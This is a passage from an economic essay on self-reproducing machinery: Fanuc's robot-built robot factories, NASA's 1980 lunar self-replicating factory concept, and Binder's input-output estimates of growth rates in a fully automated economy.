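| Factory wages and salaries | $256 | $256 |
| Rent, interest and profits | $45 | $0 |
| Other expenses, such as depreciation, insurance and advertising | $179 | $108 |
| Distribution | $200 | $108 |
| Total | $1,000 | $705 |

Pay thus made up about 70 percent of the price once Jerome had traced it back through the suppliers. The other 30 percent covered profits, rent and taxes as well as the use of machines, so the machine share was below 30 percent. Gaggl and colleagues' recent data give a rough figure of 29 percent for capital goods in general. The methods are too different for a close comparison, but there is no sign that a century of mechanisation greatly raised machines' share of the cost of making machines.

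Chip-making depends far more on equipment. Cummins and Violante mention that Intel alone spent an average of more than $2 billion a year on plants, equipment and research over two decades. However, the expensive machines in a chip factory print, etch and coat silicon wafers. They contain computers but are not computers themselves, so cheaper computers lower the cost of making chips only through the computers that the factory and its suppliers use.

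A rough calculation shows that computer prices fell faster than machine tool prices mostly because computer making improved faster, and self-use can only have amplified that progress. If wages rise by 1 percent a year relative to consumer prices, machine tools became about 1.2 percent cheaper a year relative to wages, and computers about 17 percent. At a machine share of 0.3, the amplification formula implies that machine tool builders improved by a little over 0.8 percent a year. If computer makers had improved at the same rate, a 17 percent fall in price would require them to spend about 95 percent of their costs on computers, or on other equipment whose price falls just as fast, which no computer maker does.

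The production network data of McNerney and colleagues lead to a similar conclusion, although they leave out purchases of new equipment. In both electrical equipment and machinery, prices relative to wages fell about 2.1 times as fast as the industry's own productivity grew. Cheaper inputs therefore added proportionally as much to the price decline in machinery as in electrical equipment, and prices fell faster in electrical equipment because its own productivity grew faster.

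Across the US economy, the accumulation of machines may even have slowed the fall in their relative price. Cummins and Violante put capital's share of income at 26 percent in the industries that mainly produce investment goods and at 45 percent in the rest, so consumer goods and services gained more from growth in capital per worker. They estimate that the relative price of equipment would otherwise have fallen nearly 0.9 percentage points a year faster. Machines helped make machines cheaper relative to wages, as Albus expected, but they lowered the cost of other goods more.

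### Smaller parts, larger sales and cheaper labour

Miniaturisation is the strongest rival explanation for the fall in computer prices. According to *U.S. Economic Growth in the Information Age*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the first logic chip in 1971 had 2,300 transistors and the Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million, or about 18,000 times as many. Engineers got more computing out of each chip by making its parts smaller, but smaller parts would not help with most of the work that a lathe or a robot arm does.

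This also fits the order in which other products became cheaper. Communication equipment, which is mostly electronics, comes right after computers and packaged software. Industrial equipment improved by 3.6 percent a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.3 percent over the postwar period. Cummins and Violante interpret the faster improvement of most equipment in that decade as a result of information technology spreading into other kinds of machines.

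Albus's explanation still partly applies here. Engineers could hardly have laid out and checked 42 million transistors without computers, so each generation of computers probably helped bring about the next. But computers helped mainly with design, which made new products possible. This differs from cheaper machines lowering the cost of building the same machine again.

The effect of scale on prices is harder to assess. Computer makers can spread the cost of a design or a factory over millions of units, far more than any robot maker sells. Unit costs also tend to fall as producers gain experience, a pattern called the learning curve. The Chicago Fed article reports that the relative price of equipment tends to fall most when the economy and investment are growing quickly. This could be because larger sales lower costs, or because new technology lowers the price and firms respond by investing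 more.

Cheaper labour abroad could substantially lower the price of ordinary machinery. In Jerome's breakdown, labour accounts for $705 of a $1,000 machine. If the builder and all its suppliers and distributors moved to a country where equally productive labour cost a quarter as much, the price would fall to about $470. Spread over 30 years, that is a fall of 2.5 percent a year, close to the 2.8 percent by which official equipment prices fell relative to consumer prices between 1970 and 2017. This is an extreme case, since workers in low-wage countries were often less productive and distribution has to stay near the customer. Relocation could therefore account for much of a modest fall in price, but not a 3,000-fold fall, and further savings end once no country has cheaper labour.

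Cummins and Violante estimate that profit margins also fell in the industries that produce investment goods, from 23 percent in the 1950s to 7 percent in the early 1980s, faster than in the rest of the economy. They think this could have led them to overstate technical change by about a quarter of a percentage point a year. That is small compared with the fall in computer prices but larger than the yearly fall in the official price of machine tools.

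Price indexes alone cannot show how much of the fall in robot prices came from miniaturisation, cheaper labour or larger scale. Researchers would need the price of a robot with a fixed reach, payload and precision over many years, with separate costs for the controller, mechanical parts, assembly and installation. If miniaturisation is the main cause, most of the saving should be in the controller. If cheaper labour is the main cause, assembly costs should drop when production moves and then level off. To measure the effect of scale, researchers could compare makers in the same country whose sales grew at different rates.

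To isolate the effect of self-use, researchers would also need to know how much robot makers spend on robots of their own kind. If self-use lowers prices, the price of the robots a maker uses should fall before the price of the robots it sells, with a delay that depends on how quickly the maker replaces its equipment. The most direct evidence would come from comparing a maker that starts using its own robots for assembly with a competitor that doesn't but has similar products, sales and wages.

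## Factories that make their own equipment

Fanuc, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controls, has used its own robots to make robot parts since 1981. Its factories come closest to a real test of Albus's loop, but they have always depended on people and outside suppliers. Engineers use the term "closure" for the fraction of parts, materials, energy and control that a production system can supply for itself.

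### Why the last few percent matter

A system with full closure could copy itself from raw materials without outside help. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, cite earlier studies of space manufacturing that put achievable closure at 90 to 96 percent. The rest was "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make. Those studies concerned factories that made other products, not copies of themselves.

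Freitas and Gilbreath measure the gap by weight, which makes sense for the Moon because launch costs depend on it. On Earth the cost of the missing parts matters more. Suppose a factory makes 95 percent of a robot by weight, but the chips, sensors and bearings it buys account for 40 percent of the cost. Even if everything else became free, a robot would still cost 40 percent as much as before. The bought parts also limit growth. If suppliers can increase output by only 10 percent a year, robot production can't grow faster than that for long, and the price of the parts will probably rise.

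A factory can add machines to make the missing parts, but those machines have parts of their own. If making each kind of part requires an average of 0.8 new kinds, a factory that starts with 1,000 kinds must eventually make 5,000. If the average is one or more, the number of kinds grows without limit.

Simpler designs need fewer outside parts but may work less well. The RepRap, a 3D printer that can print its own plastic parts, still needs motors, electronics and metal parts from elsewhere. *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting* (Ellery, 2017) proposed printing the motors too and replacing chips with vacuum tubes, which a factory could make from lunar materials. Ellery had built motors with printed cores but had not yet printed any electronics, and expected printed motors to perform worse than ordinary ones at first. Worse performance may be acceptable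 on the Moon in exchange for needing fewer parts from Earth, but for a factory on Earth it is usually cheaper to buy the chips.

### A factory for the Moon

The 1980 NASA study that took up Albus's argument also outlined a lunar factory intended to reach full closure. A 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. It would mine the surrounding soil and make parts and machines from it under a roof of solar cells. In one working year it would produce 100 tons of its own components, enough to build a copy of itself.

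The team largely chose these two numbers in advance. A hundred tons was roughly the payload of four Apollo missions and was within the range of earlier proposals. The team chose a replication time of one year for similar reasons, then estimated what equipment such a factory would need. The estimates totaled 63 to 146 tons, with most of the uncertainty in the chemical plant. The team allowed another 3 tons for a plant to make the electronics but did not include them in the total.

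Freitas and Gilbreath also report how much lunar soil a factory would need to process to get all the chemical elements it needs. The proposed design used 18 elements and required 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. A factory using the 84 elements that American industry uses would require almost 3,000 kilograms. But in every case they examined, more than 90 percent of the material could be obtained from 2 to 14 kilograms of soil. They concluded that full closure was possible in principle, but that importing the last 5 to 10 percent might well be cheaper.

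The idea was attractive because factories that copied themselves could increase output quickly. According to Freitas and Merkle, a NASA working group calculated in 1979 that a 100-ton factory would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells if it could not copy itself, but less than 20 if it could. The 1980 team estimated that output could reach about a million tons a year after ten working years, assuming that all existing factories cooperate on each new one. Each copy then starts contributing sooner, and capacity grows 2.7-fold a year. If each factory builds only its own copy, capacity doubles each year and output reaches about 51,000 tons. Each working year takes two calendar years in the team's table, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the lunar night.

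The team proposed starting with a robot that assembles another robot from ready-made modules. Later versions would use smaller and smaller components, and eventually make the machines that produce them. NASA's new leadership did not fund the plan. Toth-Fejel (2004), in *Modeling Kinematic Cellular Automata*, found that no useful self-replicating machine yet existed 23 years after the study. Two university prototypes had shown parts of the process. A person had to steer one by hand, and the other assembled a copy of itself from a few parts but could not make its own controller.

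### Fanuc's first robot factory

Japan's programme was closer to ordinary industry. The government study of 1973 to 1976 envisaged a ten-person plant that ran around the clock and could make about 2,000 different parts. A seven-year national research programme followed, with a budget of 12 billion yen (about $57 million). According to Freitas and Merkle, it aimed to develop the technology to design and run a "flexible manufacturing system complex", a group of automated machines that can switch between products. By 1980 three government institutes and twenty companies were working on the methods.

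Fanuc, then called Fujitsu Fanuc, opened its robot factory near Mount Fuji in January 1981. It planned to spend $38 million on the plant and produce about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in the first year, with a staff of 100. Within five years, the plant was supposed to produce $300 million a year with 200 people, partly by using robots it had made. That would roughly double annual output per person, from $700,000 to $1.5 million.

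In November 1982, the American programme *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report* broadcast a Japanese television film about the plant under the title *Robots in Japan*. The film describes automatic vehicles carrying metal blanks of up to 500 kilograms to 29 computer-controlled machine tools, which drilled and cut them into parts and changed their own tools. About 100 people worked there during the day, when such a plant would normally have required 500, and one watchman was on duty at night. The plant was scheduled to make 50 robots and 200 machine tools a month.

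Most of the daytime staff did work the robots could not, maintaining the equipment and assembling the parts into finished products, according to *Fanuc Ltd*, a company history by Sun and Salamie. Fanuc's president, Seiuemon Inaba, gave the factory "about 65 marks out of 100" in the film because assembly still needed people. He expected robots to manage simple assembly within five years and complex assembly within ten.

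Cooper's May 1981 newspaper article *Brother Robot* put the plant's cost at $45 million and its output at 350 robots a month. The output figure is hard to believe, because The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1983 that Fanuc was about to double production to around 185 a month.

### Did the plant fail?

Freitas and Merkle write that the first plant was economically unsuccessful, eventually shut down, and was "reborn" in April 1998, but the evidence for this is thin. They took the claim of failure from a 2000 manuscript by Toth-Fejel. Their source for the 1998 date is a company notice titled "New Robot Factory started the full Operation", which suggests a new plant rather than a reopened one.

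Other accounts make a long shutdown of robot production unlikely. Besides the expansion in 1983, Sun and Salamie describe a highly automated Fanuc plant in the early 1990s that could make 1,000 robots a month more cheaply than competitors. Sakakibara (1996), in *An Innovative Automatic Assembly System*, reports that a two-armed robot with cameras and force sensors was assembling small robots in a Fanuc factory two years before the supposed restart. The original plant may still have lost money or closed, but Fanuc did not give up on using robots to make robots.

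Fanuc was also very profitable. In the year to March 1987 its sales fell by 29 percent, but its profit before tax was 28 percent of sales, according to Fortune's *Japan's Robot King Wins Again* (1987). American robot makers had losses equal to about half their sales. Fortune attributed Fanuc's success to having the lowest costs, and reported that its main site had more than 400 robots and slightly fewer production workers.

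Fanuc's motor factory shows most clearly where the savings came from. It had 70 workers and 130 robots, made 18,000 motors a month and had cost $32 million. It reportedly needed a tenth as many workers as a conventional plant. This required engineers to redesign the motors with far fewer parts. They later cut the number of parts in a motor controller from 1,070 to 573, and robots then assembled it in 6 minutes instead of 90.

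If each of the 70 remaining workers cost $30,000 a year, wages still came to about $10 per motor. Replacing all of them could save no more than that, and further savings had to come from better designs, cheaper materials or cheaper equipment.

Fanuc's high margins also suggest that it kept much of the savings instead of passing them on to customers, which weakens the loop.

The company's later record suggests that automation can make up for high wages. When competitors moved to China around 2000, Fanuc stayed in Japan and opened a plant that could run for 30 days without interruption. It is hard to say how much of its cost advantage came from using its own robots, because Fanuc also made its own controls, an expensive part of a robot, and sold enough of them to spread the design cost over many units.

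### Robots that build robots today

By 2021 Fanuc was making about 8,000 robots a month and had the capacity for 11,000, according to *FANUC produces 750000th robot*, an announcement on the website of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. Fanuc itself spoke that year of "fully automated factories", but its own description of the work, in *Introduction of Factories*, is more modest:

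| Work | How Fanuc does it |
|---|---|
| Machining robot parts | Robots load the machine tools, which can run unattended through nights and weekends |
| Making cabinets for robot controllers | Robots handle the cutting, bending, welding and painting |
| Building the amplifiers that drive the motors | Robots do every step, including testing |
| Finishing robots | Automatic transport and testing after assembly |
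| Assembling spindles and heavy parts for other machines | Workers and robots do it together |

Fanuc routinely uses robots to make robot parts on a large scale. At one site, 13 groups of machines make these parts, each with four to six machine tools and as many robots, according to Fanuc's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*. The robots find each part with a camera and try again if the camera fails to detect it, so a small error doesn't stop the line. Fanuc also makes its own motors, castings and plastic parts, so its closure is high for a manufacturer. It is still far from complete, as Fanuc lists no factory for chips, bearings or raw metal.

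Fanuc uses few robots itself compared with the number it sells. Anderson (2014), in *More Robots = More Jobs*, reported that more than 2,700 were at work in 20 of its factories. If robots last ten years, Fanuc needs about 270 new ones a year to maintain that number, which is 0.3 percent of its output at the 2021 production rate. In the formula for the price of the next machine, *a* would then be about 0.003, and halving the price of robots would make the next robot less than 0.2 percent cheaper.

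Fanuc probably uses more robots now than in 2014, and its suppliers use them too. But even with ten times as many, cheaper robots would directly lower the cost of making robots only slightly. Robots reduce Fanuc's costs mainly by replacing labour and allowing expensive machine tools to run at night. For this feedback loop to become strong, the machine tools, moulds and buildings would also have to become much cheaper.

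Fanuc's production also hasn't grown like the lunar factory's. It rose from a planned 50 robots a month in 1981 to 8,000 in 2021, growing about 13 or 14 percent a year and doubling every five or six years. The spare capacity in 2021 suggests that demand, rather than a shortage of robots to build robots, limited production at that point.

According to Freitas and Merkle, by 2004 Yaskawa was also using robots to make robot parts, and Yamazaki Mazak was machining parts for its machine tools on its own automated systems. Yaskawa has since planned a factory to make robots, starting with their motor components. It was due to open in 2025 and raise the group's capacity from 5,400 robots a month to about 8,000, according to Fukuoka Prefecture's *Yaskawa Electric to Build New Factory for Robot Production*.

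New sites still require people. In March 2026, Fanuc announced a $90 million building in Michigan with space for making robots (Fanuc, 2026). According to MarkLines' *FANUC to invest USD 90 million to build new robotics factory*, the company expects to finish it in late 2027 and add 225 jobs, some of them in engineering.

### Are humanoid robots the way to close the gap?

Much of the remaining work needs hands and eyes. In *Toward deep automation*, Drexler argues that mass production depends on long chains of simple machines, each performing a single motion, so he does not see humanoid robots as the obvious way to automate this work.

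His example is a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. In a chain of 1,000 simple devices, each device makes one of the motions, so the chain finishes a product each time they all move once. Matching that output at the same speed would take 1,000 general-purpose robots, each making whole products. If a simple device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and moves ten times as fast, the chain produces ten times as much for a hundredth of the money, or 1,000 times as much per dollar.

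The comparison assumes demand for all those products. A robot that takes one second per motion and works without a break makes about 31,500 products a year. The chain costs as much as ten robots and could make 315 million, but it is cheaper only above about 315,000 products a year, even if its design costs nothing. Fanuc makes roughly 100,000 robots a year in many models, so flexible robots may well be the better choice for final assembly. Drexler's chains are better suited to making motors, since a typical industrial robot contains about six motors.

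Design is expensive, and Drexler expects AI to matter most there. If AI can design specialised machines and program the tools that make their parts, a chain could pay off at much lower volumes than today. He calls this automating "the process of automation". He cites an early sign from a Chinese company that makes a chess-playing robot. The robot's arm would have pushed the price to around $40,000, and the company says that using AI in the engineering brought the cost down to $1,000, though the saving may partly reflect a simpler arm.

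Defenders of humanoids can reply that existing factories already suit the human body. A manufacturer could put humanoids into the jobs people still do, including building humanoids, without redesigning the plant. Drexler accepts that humanoids may be useful in places built for people, but he considers the remaining factory jobs a minor part of production because simpler machines already make most of the motions. He is probably right about the motions. But if even a few steps need people, every new plant has to hire them, so those steps matter a great deal for closure.

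Drexler also objects that humanoids are costly, clumsy and slow, and cites a price of €110,000 for one robot hand. Price may be the least of these problems. Two such hands working 6,000 hours a year for five years would cost about €7 an hour, excluding repairs and the rest of the robot. If they worked at a third of human speed, they would cost about €22 for each hour of human work replaced. If they also wore out after a year, that cost would exceed €100.

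Humanoid robots are still unproven in production. In September 2025, IFR's *World Robotics 2025* (2025) reported that they were not yet in large-scale use and that manufacturers were building them for research while preparing for series production.

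## How fast capital could reproduce itself without workers

The formula for falling machine prices no longer applies when machines do all the work of making machines, including supplying materials and energy. There is no wage left to compare prices with, and the price of a machine measured in machines is always one. The number of machines can still change, so we can instead ask how fast they can multiply.

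### Growth instead of price

Suppose a machine takes *k* machine-years to build, meaning the work of *k* machines for a year, and a fraction δ of all machines wears out each year. If every machine builds other machines, the stock grows at

growth rate = 1/*k* − δ

The self-reproduction rate is the growth rate of the machine stock when all output goes back into production. If a machine takes *k* = 1.25 machine-years to build and machines wear out at a rate of δ = 0.1 a year, the self-reproduction rate is 1/1.25 − 0.1 = 0.7 a year. New machines start building as soon as they are ready, so growth compounds continuously and the stock doubles in about a year. If a machine took ten machine-years to build, the stock could only just replace itself.

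Economists call this AK growth, after the equation *Y* = *AK*, in which output *Y* is proportional to capital *K*. In the example, *A* is 1/*k*, or 0.8. If people reinvest only a share *s* of output, the growth rate is *sA* − δ, so if they reinvest half, capital grows at a rate of 0.3 a year and doubles in 2.3 years.

Ordinary economies don't grow this way because the number of workers limits how much more machines can produce. If capital receives 40 percent of income and production is Cobb-Douglas, doubling the machines with the same workers raises output by only about a third, and growth from investment alone fades. Once machines also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles both capital and labor. Trammell and Korinek conclude in their review of growth theory that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, even if people still did all the research.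 But that higher rate would stay constant unless experience or research improved the technology.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises forecasts that rely on the AK model, though it too expects AI to bring a step change in the pace of progress. Industry data can supply a value for *A*, but they can't show that it would stay the same in an economy many times larger.

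The mathematician John von Neumann modeled this kind of growth in an economy where many goods are used to make one another, and found that the highest possible growth rate equals the interest rate at which production just breaks even. If the machine with *k* = 1.25 is worth 100, a year's use of it at interest rate *r* costs 100 × (*r* + 0.1), for interest and wear. Building another takes 1.25 machine-years, so the builder breaks even when 1.25 × (*r* + 0.1) = 1, which gives *r* = 0.7, or 70 percent a year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a machine worth 100 would cost less than 19 to build. Investors would borrow as much as they could, and interest rates would rise.

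With several goods, growth also depends on the mix of goods the economy produces. Suppose that making $1 of machinery a year takes a stock of $1 of machinery and $0.50 of buildings, and that making $1 of buildings a year takes $0.50 of machinery and $0.25 of buildings. An economy that produces $200 of machinery and $100 of buildings a year needs $250 of machinery and $125 of buildings, or 1.25 years of its output of each. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, the economy can grow at a rate of 70% a year. An economy that produces $150 of each needs $225 of machinery, or 1.5 years of its machinery output. Its machinery can grow at a rate of only 57% a year, and some of its new buildings stand empty.

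In mathematical terms, 1.25 is the largest eigenvalue of the table of capital requirements. The two-to-one mix is the matching eigenvector, the only mix of outputs that requires capital in the same proportions as the outputs themselves.

### An estimate from US industry data

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applies this calculation to the US economy. Binder assumes that machines take over all work but that every industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods. Binder later summarised the series in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost.

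The main data are government input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Binder arranges the requirements in three matrices, or tables of numbers, each per dollar of an industry's yearly output:

- *M*, the materials and services that the industry uses up
- *C*, the stock of equipment and structures that it holds
- *D*, the equipment and structures that it must replace each year

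If people consume nothing, all output goes to these three uses. For a mix of outputs *x* that grows at rate *g*,

*x* = *Mx* + *Dx* + *gCx*

Only one growth rate satisfies this equation with a positive amount of every good, and it is the highest the economy can sustain. A whole economy avoids the closure problem that single factories have, because the tables contain a recipe for almost everything. Binder treats the economy as closed, so imported parts count as if American industry made them by its own methods.

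If labour were free, the result would be 0.61 a year with factories running as they do now. It would rise to 0.85 at "emergency utilisation", with plants running around the clock as in a war and stopping only for maintenance and similar needs. If no plant ever stopped, it would be 1.38. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between 0.85 and 1.38, because robots can work at night. More intensive use would wear out equipment faster, but this would lower the 0.85 figure by only about 0.025.

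Results are similar for other rich countries. With coarser data and current working hours, the average for 15 of them is 0.54 a year, the same as for the United States, ranging from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. *The Industrial Explosion* also estimates that self-replication would take roughly a year with current technology.

The estimate's biggest extrapolation is applying the average recipes of today's economy to one with a very different mix of output. At maximum growth, machinery would rise from 1.1 to 17 percent of output and construction from under 5 to almost 20 percent. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed input-output analysis, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and Binder notes that he came within a couple of percentage points. But the economy changed much less between 1945 and 1950 than today's would have to change to match Binder's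 scenario. Larger volumes might also make production more efficient, which would make the estimate too low.

The capital data are less detailed than the input-output tables. They cover only about 70 broad industries, so a specialised machine builder is assigned the average for its group. They leave out land, and they count old equipment at its depreciated value, although a building that has lost half its value may hold as many machines as a new one. If all capital worked at full capacity until it was scrapped, and was on average halfway through its life, new capacity would require about twice the capital recorded in the data. The growth rate could then be little more than half of Binder's figure.

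### Robots, computing and chips

Binder adds a robot industry and a computing industry to the tables to account for the cost of building the machines that replace workers. In the main case, a robot body costs $30,000, works almost without a break and does the work of about four full-time employees. It therefore costs roughly ten cents for each dollar of yearly wages it saves. A data centre controls the robots and replaces office workers. One server, including its share of the building and cooling, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 people.

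These costs lower the growth rate at emergency utilisation only slightly, from 0.85 to 0.79 a year. Robots make up 1.4 percent of output in the fastest-growing mix, and data centres 0.5 percent. Most of the capital that has to multiply is ordinary machinery and buildings. In Fanuc's factories, too, robots were a minor part of the equipment needed to make robots.

If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the rate falls by more than 40 percent, to 0.46, and a doubling takes 18 months instead of ten and a half. Binder's summary nonetheless describes the effect of a tenfold increase as insignificant. An increase of that size is not extreme. Two of the €110,000 robot hands that Drexler mentions would cost more than seven of Binder's complete robot bodies. The estimate of how much computing matches a human brain is even less certain, with a plausible range spanning a factor of 10,000.

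How serious the objection about chip supply is depends largely on how much computing it takes to replace a worker, which is uncertain. The United States has roughly 160 million workers. At 130 workers per server, replacing them would take about 1.2 million servers, or 10 million AI chips. If each job needed a hundred times as much computing, it would take a billion chips, and chip production could easily hold everything else back.

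*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* considers how fast the industry could expand if AI did all the engineering and planning but people still did the physical work. AI might make the engineering 100 to 1,000 times faster. But only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest chip patterns, and it builds about 65 a year. Customers wait 12 to 18 months for one, and ASML itself depends on specialised suppliers. If ASML doubled its output every 14 months, it would have to build more than 1,200 machines a year after five years.

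Capable robots would weaken this objection, since they could staff new workshops at ASML's suppliers. Part of the waiting time is also a queue, which can grow without each machine taking longer to build. Still, an average recipe for "semiconductors" can obscure dependence on a supplier whose work nobody else can yet do. An economy short of EUV machines could make more chips with older methods, but it would use more electricity and silicon for the same amount of computing.

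In chip-making, too, cheaper machines have not led to cheaper factories. According to a white paper from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), chip plants become more expensive as chips get denser, a pattern called Rock's law. The paper puts the cost of an advanced plant at $10 billion to $20 billion. Computing still became cheaper because each plant produced so much more of it. Binder's economy avoids further increases of this kind because it only copies existing plants.

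### Ore, oil and construction time

A growing economy has to mine poorer deposits. To allow for this, Binder doubles the capital needed per unit of output in mining, oil and gas, which lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70 a year. Metals account for little of the drop. Copper is the most important of them, and the copper content of its ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today. Binder expects it to fall to about 0.15 percent when the economy is ten times its present size, which would roughly triple the capital needed to mine copper. Below about 0.1 percent, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium, which is far more plentiful, could replace copper in most wiring.

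Oil would run short much sooner. The world has used about 1.6 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building a second economy of today's size would take 0.7 to 1 trillion barrels, and that there is too little oil to reach five times today's size by current methods. At the growth rates in question, the economy would otherwise reach that size within about three years. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them on such a scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

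Binder's doubled mining cost is also meant to cover the switch to clean energy, but a separate calculation in the series suggests that the switch would cost more. If all power came from solar panels with four-hour batteries, the rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45 a year at the prices expected for 2030, and to 0.37 at 2023 prices. With nuclear power, it would be about 0.50. Four hours of storage would not last through a night, so the solar figures are probably too high for an economy that runs on solar alone.

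Construction time slows growth further because a half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy expands. At a growth rate of 0.6 a year, output rises by 35 percent in six months, so capital that takes six months to become useful counts as 35 percent more capital. This adjustment is smaller when growth is slower, so Binder solves for the growth rate and the adjustment together.

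With an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures, the rate drops from 0.70 to 0.59 a year. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so an average wait of six months corresponds to about a year of building. That is close to current practice, since most factories take one to two years and Tesla's plant in Shanghai took 168 days. A two-year wait for structures would alone lower the rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

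The same waiting times would lower the solar economy's growth rate from 0.45 to roughly 0.40 a year, at which it would double every 21 months. The lower rate seems a better central figure than 0.59 for an economy that gives up fossil fuels but keeps current methods.

### What people consume

All these rates assume that people consume nothing, so Binder adds a standard model of saving in which a planner weighs consumption now against more of it later. The chosen growth rate is

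(self-reproduction rate − ρ) / η

Here ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 10 percent a year and η at 1.5, values that nearly reproduce Binder's results, the annual rate falls from 0.59 to about 0.33. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, which gives doubling times of 1.4 to 2.8 years.

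| Cumulative assumptions | Growth rate at current utilisation, per year | Growth rate at emergency utilisation, per year | Doubling time at emergency utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 0.61 | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing at central cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Twice the capital in mining, oil and gas | 0.51 | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Waiting time for new capital | 0.45 | 0.59 | 14 months |
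| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 26 months |

A rate of 0.32 compounds to 38 percent a year. Researchers often call growth in world output of 30 percent or more "explosive", but Binder's rate measures physical output, not GDP. The prices needed to convert one into the other would change radically.

Binder is more optimistic in the summary, where an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. That doubling time fits a maximum rate of about 0.83 a year, before most of the deductions in the table. At a maximum rate of 0.59, doubling would take about 28 months.

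Demand could keep up with output for three or four doublings, since Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Competition between countries could also keep investment high, because a country that fears its rival may not feel free to consume more. If two equal countries can both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will be more than twice as large as the second after two years.

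### Starting from today's factories

The self-reproduction rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy has too many shops, offices and homes and too few machine builders and metalworks, so the second part of the series models the change from today's mix, using 71 broader industries. It assumes the technology for full automation is available from the start, holds consumption at its present level, and looks for the fastest possible path.

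Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the economy makes so little of them now. Energy takes much longer because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital. At emergency utilisation and with no construction delay, energy output first doubles after 2.4 years, then again after another 1.4 years and another 1.1 years. With current working hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years. It also takes 4.3 years at emergency utilisation if half of output is invested and new capital takes six months to come into use, and the second doubling then takes 2.3 years.

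Scrapping existing buildings and machines for reuse would save a few months at most. Much of the surplus is housing, which doesn't help build factories, and people still need most of the rest.

The size of the initial investment matters little. In a simpler version of the model, diverting 13 percent of GDP into an automated sector doubles total output in about five years, and diverting 0.1 percent does so in about twelve. The smaller investment is 130 times smaller, but a sector that doubles about once a year grows about 128-fold in seven years.

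Machines would probably get more expensive in the first few years. Binder expects investors to outbid each other for machine tools and construction workers, raising prices and perhaps even leading factories to hire more people. Prices would fall only once capacity had caught up with demand, so expensive machines early on would not show that self-reproduction had failed.

Investors in the model make no mistakes, so its path is an upper limit on how fast the change could happen. The number of robots in the model rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years, while Fanuc, given the actual demand for its robots, needed four decades to reach 100,000 a year. Vasco Grilo wrote in a comment posted with Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about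 how likely it is. That seems right, because input-output tables record what equipment can produce, not whether AI will learn to do all the work or whether governments will allow it to.

### Progress that slowed self-reproduction

The third part of the series repeats the free-labour calculation with American tables going back to 1947 and finds that the self-reproduction rate has more than halved since then, which is the series' most surprising result for the regenerative argument. Some of the early data are rough, and the 1947 capital figures partly rely on the types of equipment that industries held in 1963. But the decline has a plausible explanation. Firms replaced workers with more and better machines, which raised both output per worker and the capital tied up in each unit of output.

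An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year and the use of a machine costs $15,000 a year. The old method of building a machine takes one machine-year and one and a half years of labour, which costs $90,000. The new method takes two machine-years and half a year of labour, which costs $55,000, so any firm would switch. But if labour were free and a tenth of the machines wore out each year, the stock of machines could grow by 90% a year with the old method and only 40% with the new one.

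Machines became cheaper relative to wages, as Albus expected, but their capacity to reproduce themselves without workers declined. Both changes happened because firms replaced expensive labour with cheaper machines. Decades of falling machine costs are therefore not evidence that machines could now reproduce themselves faster.

Once robots do the work, some old methods become cheaper than the new ones again. The third part puts the cost of robot labour at about 8 percent of today's wage. If a year of labour costs $4,000 and the cost of using a machine stays the same, the old method in the example costs $21,000 and the new one $32,000.

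Von Neumann's link between growth and interest strengthens the case for simpler equipment. At a continuously compounded interest rate of 60 percent, $1,000 of output ten years from now is worth about $2.50 today. A machine that lasts 30 years is then hardly worth buying if a flimsier one costs much less.

The third part estimates how much such changes could add by allowing any mix of the recipes from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for up to 97 goods that are similar enough to compare. It also removes offices, personnel departments and other things that firms need only because they employ people. With only the most comparable goods, the rate is 1.12 a year after allowing for construction time. With all 97, better management and shorter-lived equipment, it reaches 1.7 to 1.8. These higher figures are much less certain, partly because the limits on how far equipment can be slimmed down are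 an AI model's engineering guesses, not based on measurements.

### What better technology could change

Every industry needs some of its own product to expand, directly or through its suppliers. An industry's payback time is how long its capital takes to produce the amount used in making that capital. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules of energy to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day, the payback time is ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels cannot grow by more than 10 percent a day, however good its other machines are.

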